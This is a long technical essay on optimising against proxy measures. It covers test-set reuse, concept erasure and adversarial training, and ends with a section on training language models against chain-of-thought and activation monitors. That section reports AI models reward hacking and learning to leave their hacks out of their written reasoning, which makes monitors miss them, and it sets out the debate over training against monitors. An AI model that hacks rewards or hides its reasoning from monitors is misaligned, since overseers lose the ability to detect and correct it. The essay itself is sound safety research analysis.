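A test score is a proxy for accuracy on all new data, and researchers optimise it whenever they use it to choose a model. Suppose the labels are coin flips, so that no model can beat 50% on new data. The best of 100 random guessers will still score about 54% on a test set of 1,000 examples. An adaptive analyst can get a higher score by reversing the answers of every guesser that scores below 50% and then taking a majority vote of all 100. The vote will score about 60% on the test set, or about 79% with 1,000 guessers, though its accuracy on new data is still 50%.

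Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, limit this problem with a method called Thresholdout. The analyst never sees the held-out data and submits each model to a program, which compares the model's average scores on the training and held-out data. If the two scores differ by less than a set tolerance, the program reports only that they are close. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. An analyst using the coin-flip trick would then learn almost nothing, as long as the tolerance is wider than ordinary chance variation. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided the analyst does not overfit too many times.

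Famous benchmarks have mostly lacked such protection, yet they have held up fairly well. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models barely changed.

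Better models lost less accuracy on the new test sets. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. If years of reusing the original test sets had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because their designers had the most earlier scores to learn from. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were probably slightly harder. They could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images.

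The ranking survived partly because sampling error was small compared with the differences between models. For a model with 80% accuracy, a test on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.4 points. The luckiest of 100 equally good models would score about one point above their average, whereas the ImageNet models' accuracies ranged from 21% to 83%. Reusing a test set is a bigger problem when the candidates are nearly equal, as they often are at the top of a leaderboard.

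### When a proxy is safe enough

Using a measure to choose among a few dozen ordinary models is usually safe if it has already ranked similar models correctly. The main precautions are to expect the winner to be worse than its score suggests and to check it for faults, because rare, large measurement errors tend to occur among unusually high scores.

Reducing a measure's error allows more optimisation. Averaging four measures like the one in the first example, with independent errors, raises the expected G of the top-scoring model out of 100 from 1.8 to 2.2. Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics, partly because they are harder to game together, though they advise against combining them into one score. The benefit depends on the measures failing in different ways, and several statistics of the same weight spectrum would probably share many of their errors.

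Training a network by gradient descent on a proxy can be safe enough if the proxy stays close to the goal throughout training. A proper scoring rule computed on plentiful fresh data meets this condition because its only error is sampling noise. Sharpness, a reward model's score or a monitor's output may not stay close to the goal, so a practitioner who trains on one of them should measure the goal itself regularly and stop training when the goal no longer improves.

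Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that this is not enough for general-purpose AI. They say developers need a principled limit on optimisation because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and passing it could lead to an irreversible loss of control. Their premise about the breaking point has some support, since Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues could see the peak only because they had a gold reward to measure. Their suggestion that strong Goodhart failure is plausibly the default is less well supported, because it depends on the tails of errors that nobody has measured. But the case for a limit doesn't require failure to be likely. If a single failure would be irreversible, stopping after the goal starts to fall may be too late, and giving up some reward, as Karwowski and colleagues' rule does, could be reasonable.

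## Checking a trained-in property with a test that training did not use

A practitioner who trains on a proxy should also measure the goal, but some goals can't be measured directly. Nobody can try every way of recovering a person's race from a network's activations, or every small change to an image that might cause a mistake. Practitioners can only run particular tests, and a good score on the test used in training is weak evidence of how the network would do on others. In one experiment, an image classifier trained to withstand a simple attack misclassified every test image under a more thorough one.

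### Freeze, test differently, check the behaviour

The procedure has three steps:

1. Freeze the weights. During training, the network keeps adapting to its training signal, so a good score may only mean that the network is one move ahead of the test.
2. Apply a test that differs from the training signal in its data, its method or its strength. This could mean new examples, a different kind of probe, or an attack that searches for longer.
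3. Check the behaviour that the diagnostic was meant to stand for. Developers rarely care about a probe's accuracy for its own sake. They want decisions that don't depend on race, for example, or data that don't reveal a patient's medical history.

Practitioners should run the same tests on a network trained without the penalty, for comparison. If they try several probes or attacks, they should report the score of the strongest one on fresh examples.

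### An adversary at chance

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's internal activations. Developers can use a probe as a penalty by training the network to make the probe fail. A probe used this way is called an adversary.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, did this with tweets. Their network had an encoder, which turned a tweet into a list of numbers, and a classifier that used those numbers to predict whether the tweet's emojis (which they had removed) were positive or negative. An adversary tried to predict the author's race from the same numbers. The race labels were themselves estimates based on location and language, so they partly stand for dialect. The adversary minimised its own loss, while the encoder and the sentiment classifier minimised

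sentiment loss − adversary's loss

The tweets were balanced, so guessing would get race right 50% of the time. These were the results:

| Test | Accuracy at predicting race |
|---|---|
| New classifier, encoder trained without an adversary | 64.5% |
| The adversary itself, during training | 49.0% |
| New classifier, encoder trained with the adversary and then frozen | 56.0% |
| The same test on tweets that played no part in training | 59.7% |

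The new classifier had the same architecture as the adversary and trained on the same tweets, so it had no advantage in size or data. Chance does not plausibly explain the 56.0% either, because the standard error on 10,000 tweets is half a percentage point.

A likely reason is that the encoder kept changing while the adversary was learning. Suppose the encoder outputs +1 for one group and −1 for the other, and the adversary has learned this. The encoder can defeat it by swapping the signs, which removes no information. Once the adversary has learned the new signs, the encoder can swap them again. The adversary is then right about half the time on average, but a new classifier trained on any frozen copy of the encoder could identify every author's group. Real training is more complicated than this example. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out one simple alternative, that the encoder had removed the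 information only from the tweets it trained on. New classifiers could recover race from those tweets too, with 62.2% accuracy.

Strengthening the adversary had mixed results. With five adversaries at once, the new classifier's accuracy fell to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn its main task. Tripling the adversary's weight in the loss made the leak worse, with the new classifier's accuracy about 10 points from chance. Adversarial training removed some information, since 56.0% is well below 64.5%, but the adversary's own score did not measure how much remained.

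### A guarantee against linear probes

*LEACE* (2023) removes information with a formula instead of an adversary. It rests on a theorem about linear classifiers, which can only weight and add up the activations. With the usual (convex) losses, no linear classifier can beat one that gives everybody the same answer if, and only if, every group has the same average activations. LEACE equalises the averages while changing the activations as little as possible:

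x − W⁺PW(x − average x)

W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the direction that separates the groups, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two groups, LEACE removes just one direction.

Other kinds of classifier can still tell the groups apart when their averages are equal. Suppose an activation is always 0 in one group and either +1 or −1, with equal chance, in the other. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression gives everyone the same probability. But the squared activation is 0 in the first group and 1 in the second, so it identifies each person's group without error.

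He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured how much this matters in practice. They applied LEACE to embeddings of celebrity photographs (lists of 768 numbers produced by four pretrained networks) and tried to recover attributes it was meant to remove. They scored each attempt by the AUROC, the chance that a random person with the attribute gets a higher score than a random person without it. Guessing scores 0.5. The ranges cover the four networks, averaged over 85 pairs of attributes:

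| Test after LEACE | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the photographs used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear probe on new photographs | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network on new photographs | 0.863–0.903 |

The 0.5 follows from the algebra, so it would appear no matter how much information remained. Changing the type of probe exposed a large leak, and the new photographs exposed a small one, because averages that match exactly in one sample differ slightly in another.

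The third step, checking behaviour, can give yet another result. *LEACE* describes an experiment in which the method removed linear information about gender from a language model's representations of short biographies. A linear classifier then predicted each person's profession from these representations. Among people in a given profession, the typical difference between how often the classifier correctly identified that profession for women and for men fell from 0.198 to 0.084. After the researchers refitted the classifier to the altered representations, the difference rose to 0.158. The classifier therefore still treated women and men in the same profession differently, even though no linear probe could find gender in the representations it used.

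### When erasure hides the wrong thing

He and colleagues prove that this kind of problem is unavoidable when the attribute and the task are associated. Their main example is a hospital that shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The hospital wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, because a tube reveals past treatment.

In the data, 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the others. Suppose a linear detector scores images with a pneumothorax d higher on average. The diagnosis alone would then make the average score of images with tubes (0.88 − 0.11)d, or 0.77d, higher than that of images without them. LEACE forces these two averages to be equal. If d stays above zero, images with tubes must therefore score 0.77d lower than other images with the same diagnosis, so the tube remains detectable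 among patients with the same diagnosis.

The usual audits would miss this leak. A linear probe for tubes scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE. A stronger attack on all the new images scored 0.804, which looks acceptable because guessing from the diagnosis alone would score 0.886. But when He and colleagues gave the attacker the diagnosis and compared only images that shared it, the score was 0.771, well above their noise limit of 0.578. Another published method, which subtracts the overall difference between the groups, made the leak worse than it was in the untouched embeddings.

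They propose equalising the averages separately within each diagnosis. This left about as much leakage to the strongest attackers (0.767) but did much less damage to the task. A linear detector of pneumothorax scored 0.907 on the original embeddings, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after the new method.

### Erasing nonlinear information

Recent work also tries to hide information from nonlinear probes. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that a suitable nonlinear classifier could still partly recover the attribute after several earlier nonlinear methods had been applied. Some of those methods transform the activations with a fixed nonlinear function and then erase linear information from the result, which protects only against probes that are linear after that transformation. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025)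 reports that the standard version of its method struggled to remove strong linear signals unless it kept few dimensions, so a nonlinear eraser needs testing with linear probes too.

The strongest results come from Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They train an encoder to turn an activation x into a new representation z, and a decoder to rebuild x from z together with the person's gender. Because the decoder receives the gender separately, z doesn't need to contain it. The loss is

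reconstruction error + λ × (dependence between z and gender)

where the dependence measure can detect nonlinear relationships. On the biographies, new classifiers predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, which Simai and colleagues describe as roughly chance, and profession with about 74%. At a similar level of gender accuracy, the two versions of Akbari and colleagues' method kept profession accuracy at only 56% and 61%.

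Simai and colleagues also prove that perfect reconstruction and perfect independence together would guarantee complete removal. Their proof assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of gender, but profession is not, and training may not achieve either condition. Even complete removal would leave a version of the X-ray problem. For two-valued labels, He and colleagues prove that if a task and an attribute are associated, a representation that is independent of the attribute but still useful for the task must reveal something about the attribute among people with the same task label.

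The same gap between outputs and activations appears in unlearning, where developers try to make a network forget part of its training data. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) describes an image classifier whose accuracy on the forgotten class was 0.00%, although a linear probe on its activations could still identify that class 70.24% of the time. The right baseline is the probe's score on a network retrained without the class, because that network would still have learned features that help to recognise it. For another unlearning method, SCRUB, the probe scored 46.0%, which is close to that baseline, so by this test SCRUB had nearly succeeded.

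### Training against a weak attack

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that causes a classifier to make a mistake. For images, researchers often allow every pixel to change by up to ε = 8/255 of its full range. Adversarial training tries to minimise the loss under the worst allowed change:

average over the training images of [max L(x + δ) over all δ with every entry between −ε and ε]

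This resembles SAM, except that the perturbation applies to the image instead of the weights. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so training uses an approximation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, which changes every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

δ = ε × sign(∇ₓL)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, moves the result back within the limits whenever a step exceeds them, and often repeats the search from several random starting points. It is a stronger attack but takes much more computation.

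Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in several ways and tested all of them with PGD, using 50 steps from each of 10 starting points:

| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| The same, stopping early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 minutes |
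| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

Wong and colleagues call the collapse to zero catastrophic overfitting. It often happens within a couple of epochs, in a network that was reasonably robust before. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) tracked one such run. Around epoch 13, accuracy under PGD suddenly fell while accuracy under FGSM rose, on both the training and test images. Detecting the problem required a different attack, because testing held-out images with FGSM alone would have made the network look more robust just as its robustness disappeared.

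A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let δ be the change to a single pixel, between −1 and 1, and suppose the score of the correct class exceeds that of the other by

m(δ) = 0.5 − 3δ + 3δ²

The classifier is right whenever m is positive. At δ = 0 the slope is −3, so FGSM moves to δ = 1, where m is 0.5 and the classifier is still right. An attack with steps of 0.25 moves in the same direction but stops sooner. m is −0.06 after one step and −0.25 after two, so the classifier is wrong at both points. Training on one-step attacks would never correct this, because it never includes the points in between.

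Wong and colleagues found signs of this in real networks. FGSM from the original image changes each pixel by exactly ε or not at all, so the network never trains on intermediate changes. When they attacked the collapsed network with PGD, the successful changes tended to lie further inside the allowed range than those for a robust network. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) calls this gradient masking, meaning that the gradient no longer points towards changes that cause mistakes.

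Monitoring for the collapse takes little computation. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images and stopped training when accuracy under the attack suddenly dropped. Because they used this attack to choose which network to keep, its score was no longer an independent check, but their final test used a much stronger attack.

Researchers have since proposed many remedies for catastrophic overfitting. One, GradAlign, trains the network to have similar gradients on altered and unaltered images, so similar gradients afterwards would be poor evidence that it worked. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) judged that existing methods did not adequately explain the mechanism behind the overfitting. The problem is still a concern in fast training, and *SORA* (2026) includes plain FGSM training as a baseline for judging how well other methods avoid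 it.

### Why standard attack suites followed

PGD can also fail as a test. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute this to its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy. With two classes, the gradient of cross-entropy is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. If the correct class's score leads by 5, 1 − p is 0.007. Multiplying all the scores by 40 changes no decisions but reduces 1 − p to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in single precision. PGD then has no gradient to follow, so the classifier looks robust. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 classifier, and dividing its scores by a constant made PGD far more effective.

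One of their solutions is a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. For a correctly classified image it equals

−(highest score − second highest) / (highest score − third highest)

Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio loss does not change when all the classifier's scores are multiplied by the same positive number. If the correct class has the highest score, scores of 5, 3 and 1 give −0.5, and so do scores of 500, 300 and 100. They also developed a version of projected gradient descent (PGD) that adjusts its own step size. Their test suite, AutoAttack, runs this version with two losses and adds two other attacks. One of these, Square Attack, uses the classifier's outputs but not its gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it.

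AutoAttack, a fixed suite of adversarial attacks, was run on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers it was lower by more than 10%. Some of the researchers had tried to follow published guidelines for testing, but that did not prevent overestimates. A fixed suite also leaves researchers less freedom to choose weak settings.

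Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench covered more than 120 defended models and listed each one's accuracy under AutoAttack next to its best known accuracy, because another attack might do more damage. If developers choose between defences by their AutoAttack scores, the chosen defence needs a different test, preferably an attack designed for it.

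### Explanations as a training target

A classifier can be accurate for a bad reason. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) added a small grey square to a corner of each image in the MNIST set of handwritten digits. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Their network scored 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the test images, compared with 96% for a network trained and tested on ordinary MNIST.

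Input gradients, which indicate how much a small change to each pixel would affect the output, revealed the network's reliance on the square. Ross and colleagues turned this explanation into a penalty:

λ × Σ [A × ∂(sum of the log probabilities of all classes)/∂x]²

The sum runs over every pixel x of every training image. A is 1 for pixels a person has marked as irrelevant and 0 for the rest. The penalty therefore discourages the network from responding to the marked pixels, but does not specify what it should use instead. Ross and colleagues report that it overcame the problem with the grey squares.

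A second experiment used tiny coloured images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Without a penalty, the network consistently learned the corner rule. Penalising the corners made it switch to the top-row rule, and marking 50 images (0.2% of the dataset) was enough if every training batch included some of them. At intermediate penalty strengths, the network used a mixture of the two rules.

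A network can rely on a feature even when its gradient for that feature is small, because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose a classifier's score is 10 whenever a square's brightness is above 0.6 and −10 whenever it is below 0.4, with a steep slope in between. If every training image has a brightness of 0 or 1, the gradient for the square is zero on all of them, and so is a penalty on that gradient. Yet changing the brightness from 1 to 0 reverses the prediction.

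A network's explanations can also change when the reasons for its predictions do not. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) altered the weights of image classifiers so that their explanations became misleading while their accuracy stayed about the same. In one version, the heat maps meant to mark the important parts of an image highlighted the wrong location. The paper used a pixel-removal test to check whether the alteration had also changed what the networks relied on. If removing the pixels that the original heat map marked damages the altered network's predictions as much as it damaged the original network's, the altered network still depends on those pixels and only the explanation has changed.

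### Changing the feature itself

The most direct check on an explanation penalty is to change the penalised feature and see whether the predictions change. In the digit experiment, training images of 7s had a square of shade 80 and those of 3s had one of shade 180. A practitioner can take test images of 7s, change only the square's shade from 80 to 180, and count how many predictions change. Repeating the test on the unpenalised network gives a baseline. The edits should cover the whole range of values that the feature takes in practice, since predictions may change only when the edit is large.

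The effect of removing a feature is harder to interpret. Ross and colleagues combined flower and tumour measurements into one artificial dataset in which either set could predict the label. Removing the flower measurements at test time lowered accuracy from 92% to 81%, which suggests that the network relied on them. But accuracy may also fall because inputs with missing features look unlike the training data. Replacing a feature's values with those from another example, instead of removing them, reduces this problem.

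Sometimes nobody can edit the feature convincingly, but there are natural examples with and without it. Chest tubes are a known shortcut for pneumothorax classifiers, because doctors insert a tube to treat the condition. He and colleagues' results show how well a linear detector told images with a pneumothorax from images with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube:

| Images with a pneumothorax | Original embeddings | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
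|---|---|---|---|
| Without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| With a tube | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |

On the original embeddings, the detector did better on images with a tube, as expected from a shortcut. LEACE reversed the difference instead of removing it, and made the detector worse even on images without tubes. A developer who checked only that a linear probe could no longer predict whether a tube was present might have concluded that the detector now relied on the lung.

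The same approach applies to other penalties based on interpretability. In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) measured how well the neurons of an image classifier covered a list of concepts such as "stairs" and "plane". A badly trained network had worse coverage than a well-trained one, so they added coverage to the loss, and they report better accuracy and interpretability. Their penalty used one automatic tool to label each neuron with a concept. Labelling the neurons with a different tool would give a fairer test of whether they became more diverse. Held-out accuracy does not measure that diversity.

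### How independent the test must be

A test needs to change whatever part of the training signal the network could have exploited. For Elazar and Goldberg, training a new classifier of the same kind was enough, because the encoder had adapted to one particular adversary. For FGSM training, new images would not have helped, because the network had adapted to the attack. After LEACE, more linear probes on the fitting data would all give the same result. A practitioner can therefore list the ways a network could lower the penalty without acquiring the property, then choose tests that would catch each one.

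Failing a test can be conclusive, but only about a narrow claim. If an attack finds a small change to an image that causes a mistake, the classifier is not robust on that image. If a probe beats chance on fresh data, the network encodes the information, although it may not use it in its decisions. The penalty may still have helped a network that fails, and comparison with the unpenalised baseline can show whether it did. If developers then train against the failed test, it becomes part of the training signal and they need a new test.

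Passing a test only puts a bound on the problem. Accuracy under an attack is an upper limit on accuracy under the worst allowed change, because a better search might find more mistakes. A probe's accuracy is a lower limit on how much information someone could recover. Sampling error loosens both limits. If changing a feature alters none of 300 predictions, the true rate of altered predictions could still be about 1%.

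Mathematical verification can occasionally show how much a test missed. Wong and colleagues calculated the exact robustness of a small MNIST network at one perturbation size. Its accuracy was 97.53% under PGD but 96.8% under the worst possible changes, so PGD had missed mistakes on about 0.7% of the images. They could not do the same for larger networks in a reasonable time. For hidden information, it may be impossible in general to rule out that a test missed something. *LEACE* points out that a representation could in principle contain an attribute in encrypted form, which no practical probe could read.

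A claim about a trained-in property should therefore name the tests behind it. Reporting "46.06% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and 10 starting points", rather than just calling a network "robust", gives other people a specific result they can try to lower.

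## Language-model monitors: kept for testing or used in training

Training against a test is especially serious when the test is a monitor, a program that checks a language model's reasoning or activations for signs of unwanted behaviour. The training may improve the model, but it also makes the monitor's later readings harder to trust. Researchers disagree about whether training against a monitor is ever worthwhile, partly because few experiments have measured how much less trustworthy the readings become.

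### Reading reasoning and activations

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. For example, a model asked for 17 × 24 might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then answer 408. The steps are part of the computation because the model uses them as input when it writes the rest. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that standard models cannot reason at length without writing the steps down. Harm that takes long planning should therefore leave a trace in the text, but harm that takes little reasoning may not. The Forum also warns that very advanced models may learn to hide their intentions.

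A chain-of-thought monitor is usually a second language model that reads the first model's written reasoning. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, used one to look for reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it earns a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as getting a program to pass its tests when it doesn't do what it should. They found that reading the reasoning could be far more effective than reading only actions and outputs, and that a weaker model (GPT-4o) could monitor a stronger one (o3-mini).

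An activation monitor instead reads the numbers inside the network, often with a probe, so it could in principle detect something that never appears in the model's text.

### Two explanations for a falling flag rate

Suppose a model misbehaves in 200 of 1,000 runs, and a monitor catches 90% of the bad runs without ever flagging a good one. It flags 180 runs. The developers then train the model to avoid flags, and the monitor flags only 18. At least two explanations fit:

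| Explanation | Bad runs | Share caught | Runs flagged | Bad runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour improved | 20 | 90% | 18 | 2 |
| The monitor got worse at detecting it | 200 | 9% | 18 | 182 |

The number of flags is the number of bad runs multiplied by the share caught, and training can lower either. Putting more runs through the same monitor would estimate the 1.8% flag rate more precisely, but only evidence from outside the monitor can help show whether there are fewer bad runs or the monitor is missing a larger share of them.

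Such evidence can be easy to get when the bad behaviour is faking test results, because developers can run the model's programs on tests the model never saw. Among 50 unflagged runs chosen at random, they should expect about 0.1 bad runs under the first explanation and about 9 under the second. If the second is true, the chance of finding none is below one in 10,000. Checking for deception is much harder, because the model's intentions may be visible only in the reasoning or activations that the monitor reads.

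### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Google had outside evidence of this kind for one training run. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a case in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered a model's written reasoning. The detailed figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. They count three different things:

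- Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent over the course of training. This figure describes the model's language, so it doesn't mean that the model took 61% fewer shortcuts.
- Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. This is the evidence from outside the reasoning.
- The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This is a share of the hacks, not of all runs.

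The first figure would be misleading alone, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose there were 1,000 hacks at the start and the number grew by 26%, in line with the features. Mentioned hacks would then have fallen by about 10%, from 888 to about 801, while the terms fell by 61%. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 112 to about 459. A monitor that relied on those terms would therefore have made the penalty seem much more effective than it was.

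In a comparable run after Google removed the visibility of the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, but it is not evidence that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, because ordinary training on exploitable tasks could also produce that rise. The run was small and no production model came from it, so the size of the effect may be different in larger runs.

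Baker and colleagues had earlier found that a little training on a monitor's score made models more capable and better behaved, but that with heavier optimisation, models could learn to get good scores without changing their behaviour.

Kaufmann and colleagues propose a way to predict when training on reasoning will do damage. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), an essay that surveys the dispute, reproduces their abstract. They split the reward into one part that depends on the output and another that depends on the reasoning, and ask whether the two conflict. The two apparently conflicted in Google's run, because the model could still score well by taking shortcuts but lost points for mentioning them. Kaufmann and colleagues found that conflicting rewards made reasoning harder to monitor. Their framework predicts that unrelated rewards, perhaps including one for clear writing,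 should do no harm.

Other developers have had similar accidents. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that 8% of training episodes exposed the models' reasoning for Anthropic's Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The review mainly assesses OpenAI's evidence about its own accident, in which some of the language models that graded training runs could see the reasoning. OpenAI's score for how well monitors work stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood Research judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern raised by the accident.

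The remaining concern is that the model may have learned to leave out rare but important statements. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the runs for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model had mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those runs, and the grader had marked it down each time, only 15 runs in a million would have been affected. The training was so large that the model might still have learned to stop mentioning the goal, and an average score would hardly have changed. A steady score is therefore good evidence against a general loss of monitorability, but weak evidence that no single important signal has disappeared. Redwood Research put the probability of this kind of suppression at perhaps 3%.

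### The case for keeping monitors out of training

In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's final output. They should never train on the method by which it reached the output, or on the tool they use to inspect that method. The argument has four premises:

1. Good outputs can come from bad reasoning, so developers need a tool that shows how the model reached them.
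2. A penalty based on the tool's flags treats good behaviour and undetected bad behaviour alike.
3. With enough optimisation, training will find undetected bad behaviour. Mowshowitz expects models to find good behaviour first, because it is easier to learn.
4. The failures that remain are then the ones the tool misses, so developers lose sight of the model where they most need to see it.

The second premise follows from how such a penalty works. The third is an empirical claim, and much of the dispute is about how widely it holds. The fourth assumes that developers have no other tool that would catch what the first tool misses.

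The survey essay quotes a comment in which Bronson Schoen defends the fourth premise. Schoen argues that developers who train on behaviour can still check the reasoning behind it, and those who train on reasoning can still check the activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour seems to disappear, they have nothing left to check. On this view, interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, would be most valuable as a held-out test.

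Keeping a monitor out of training is difficult because, as Mowshowitz points out, every decision based on the monitor applies some pressure to the model. For example, developers may repair the flawed training tasks that a monitor reveals, leaving the model to exploit the flaws the monitor misses. Baker and colleagues also raised this possibility but had found no evidence of it.

### The case for research on training with internals

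In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026), who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, calls for research into what happens when model internals are used in training, but does not propose that developers start training their best models this way. All training optimises some stand-in for what developers want, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow behaviour as a target but forbid activations. Some goals may also be easier to specify using internals, such as that a model should not behave well only because it knew someone was watching.

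The parallel between behaviour and activations doesn't by itself show that training on activations is safe, since one could accept it and conclude that training on behaviour is also a mistake. The survey essay describes John Wentworth's view that penalising bad outputs is already a mistake because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good. Few developers would go that far, since current methods for making models helpful and honest depend on judging outputs.

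Nanda also questions how much would be lost, because a held-out test is valuable only if it works and he does not yet trust any lie detector for language models. This objection weakens the case for a ban today, but it would matter less if the tools improved.

On the third premise, Nanda expects the result to depend on how the probe is used in training. Developers can put a probe's score in the loss and let gradients flow through the probe, or use the score only as a reward, which provides much less information about the probe during training. Nanda considers the second less worrying. A commenter on the post expected the reverse, because whatever a model learned from the reward might defeat other probes too. Nanda replied that this was an empirical question.

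Nanda guesses that developers who train a model against a fixed probe could probably fit a new probe to the finished model. Refitting the probe every 100 steps would make the training more effective, but might eventually produce a model that no probe of that kind can read. Elazar and Goldberg's tweet classifier provides some evidence on this. Its adversary kept learning throughout training, and reduced but did not eliminate what a new classifier could recover. That network was tiny by current standards, so the result may not hold for a large language model.

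Misbehaviour is also easier to discourage when the network can do the task well without it, because the penalty only has to make the alternative score better than misbehaving. If misbehaving is the only way to do well, training will keep working against any penalty on it. Ross and colleagues' small coloured images were an example of the easier case, because the network could switch to a second rule that worked equally well.

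Schoen's main reply to Nanda is that developers tend to adopt a useful technique unless someone has shown that it does harm. A method that seems to stop reward hacking could therefore enter use before anyone has a trustworthy way to check it. Nanda answers that other researchers could easily run the check, and that "model internals" covers many tools, so nonlinear probes may still work if training defeats linear ones. Both points are reasonable, but the second is unproven until someone measures which tools fail together.

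### Choosing what a model learns from each example

Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to control what a model learns from each piece of training data. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) gives the example of a text that solves a mathematics problem in the style of a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts improves the model's mathematics but also teaches it to talk like a pirate. Goodfire wants the model to learn the mathematics without the pirate style.

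To see what a text would teach, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, to which researchers attach labels such as "pirate speech". Each feature has a direction v in the space of activations. Its score for the text is

average over tokens of a × (v · g)

where a is how active the feature is at a token and g is the gradient there. A score far from zero suggests that training on the text would noticeably affect the feature. The obvious next step, removing the pirate direction from the gradient, fails because the model finds another way to represent the style. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid this problem by not working against what the data teach, but describes its current techniques as suited to relatively simple behaviours.

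Selecting lessons in this way also depends on complete and accurate labels. If a text teaches something the autoencoder doesn't represent, nobody can choose to discard that lesson. Such a gap is tolerable for pirate speech, which anyone can notice in the output, but much less so for deception, which is harder to notice.

Goodfire's most relevant result is on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Goodfire used a probe to provide rewards for reinforcement learning, but ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The method reduced hallucinations and kept working over billions of tokens of training. The probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model, which Goodfire found surprising.

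The frozen copy may explain much of this. If the copy reads the text that the trained model writes, changes to the trained model's activations affect the reward only if they also change the text. The set-up is then more like an ordinary reward model, which scores outputs, than a penalty on the trained model's own activations. The result is encouraging for frozen copies but weak evidence about direct penalties.

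### Separating what the monitor reads from what the reward changes

Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with Mowshowitz about straightforward training of language models on interpretability tools. The exception would be tools thorough enough to detect all bad reasoning, which Byrnes thinks are unlikely. But Byrnes argues that a different kind of system could avoid the most obvious problem if the reward did not directly update the part that the monitor reads.

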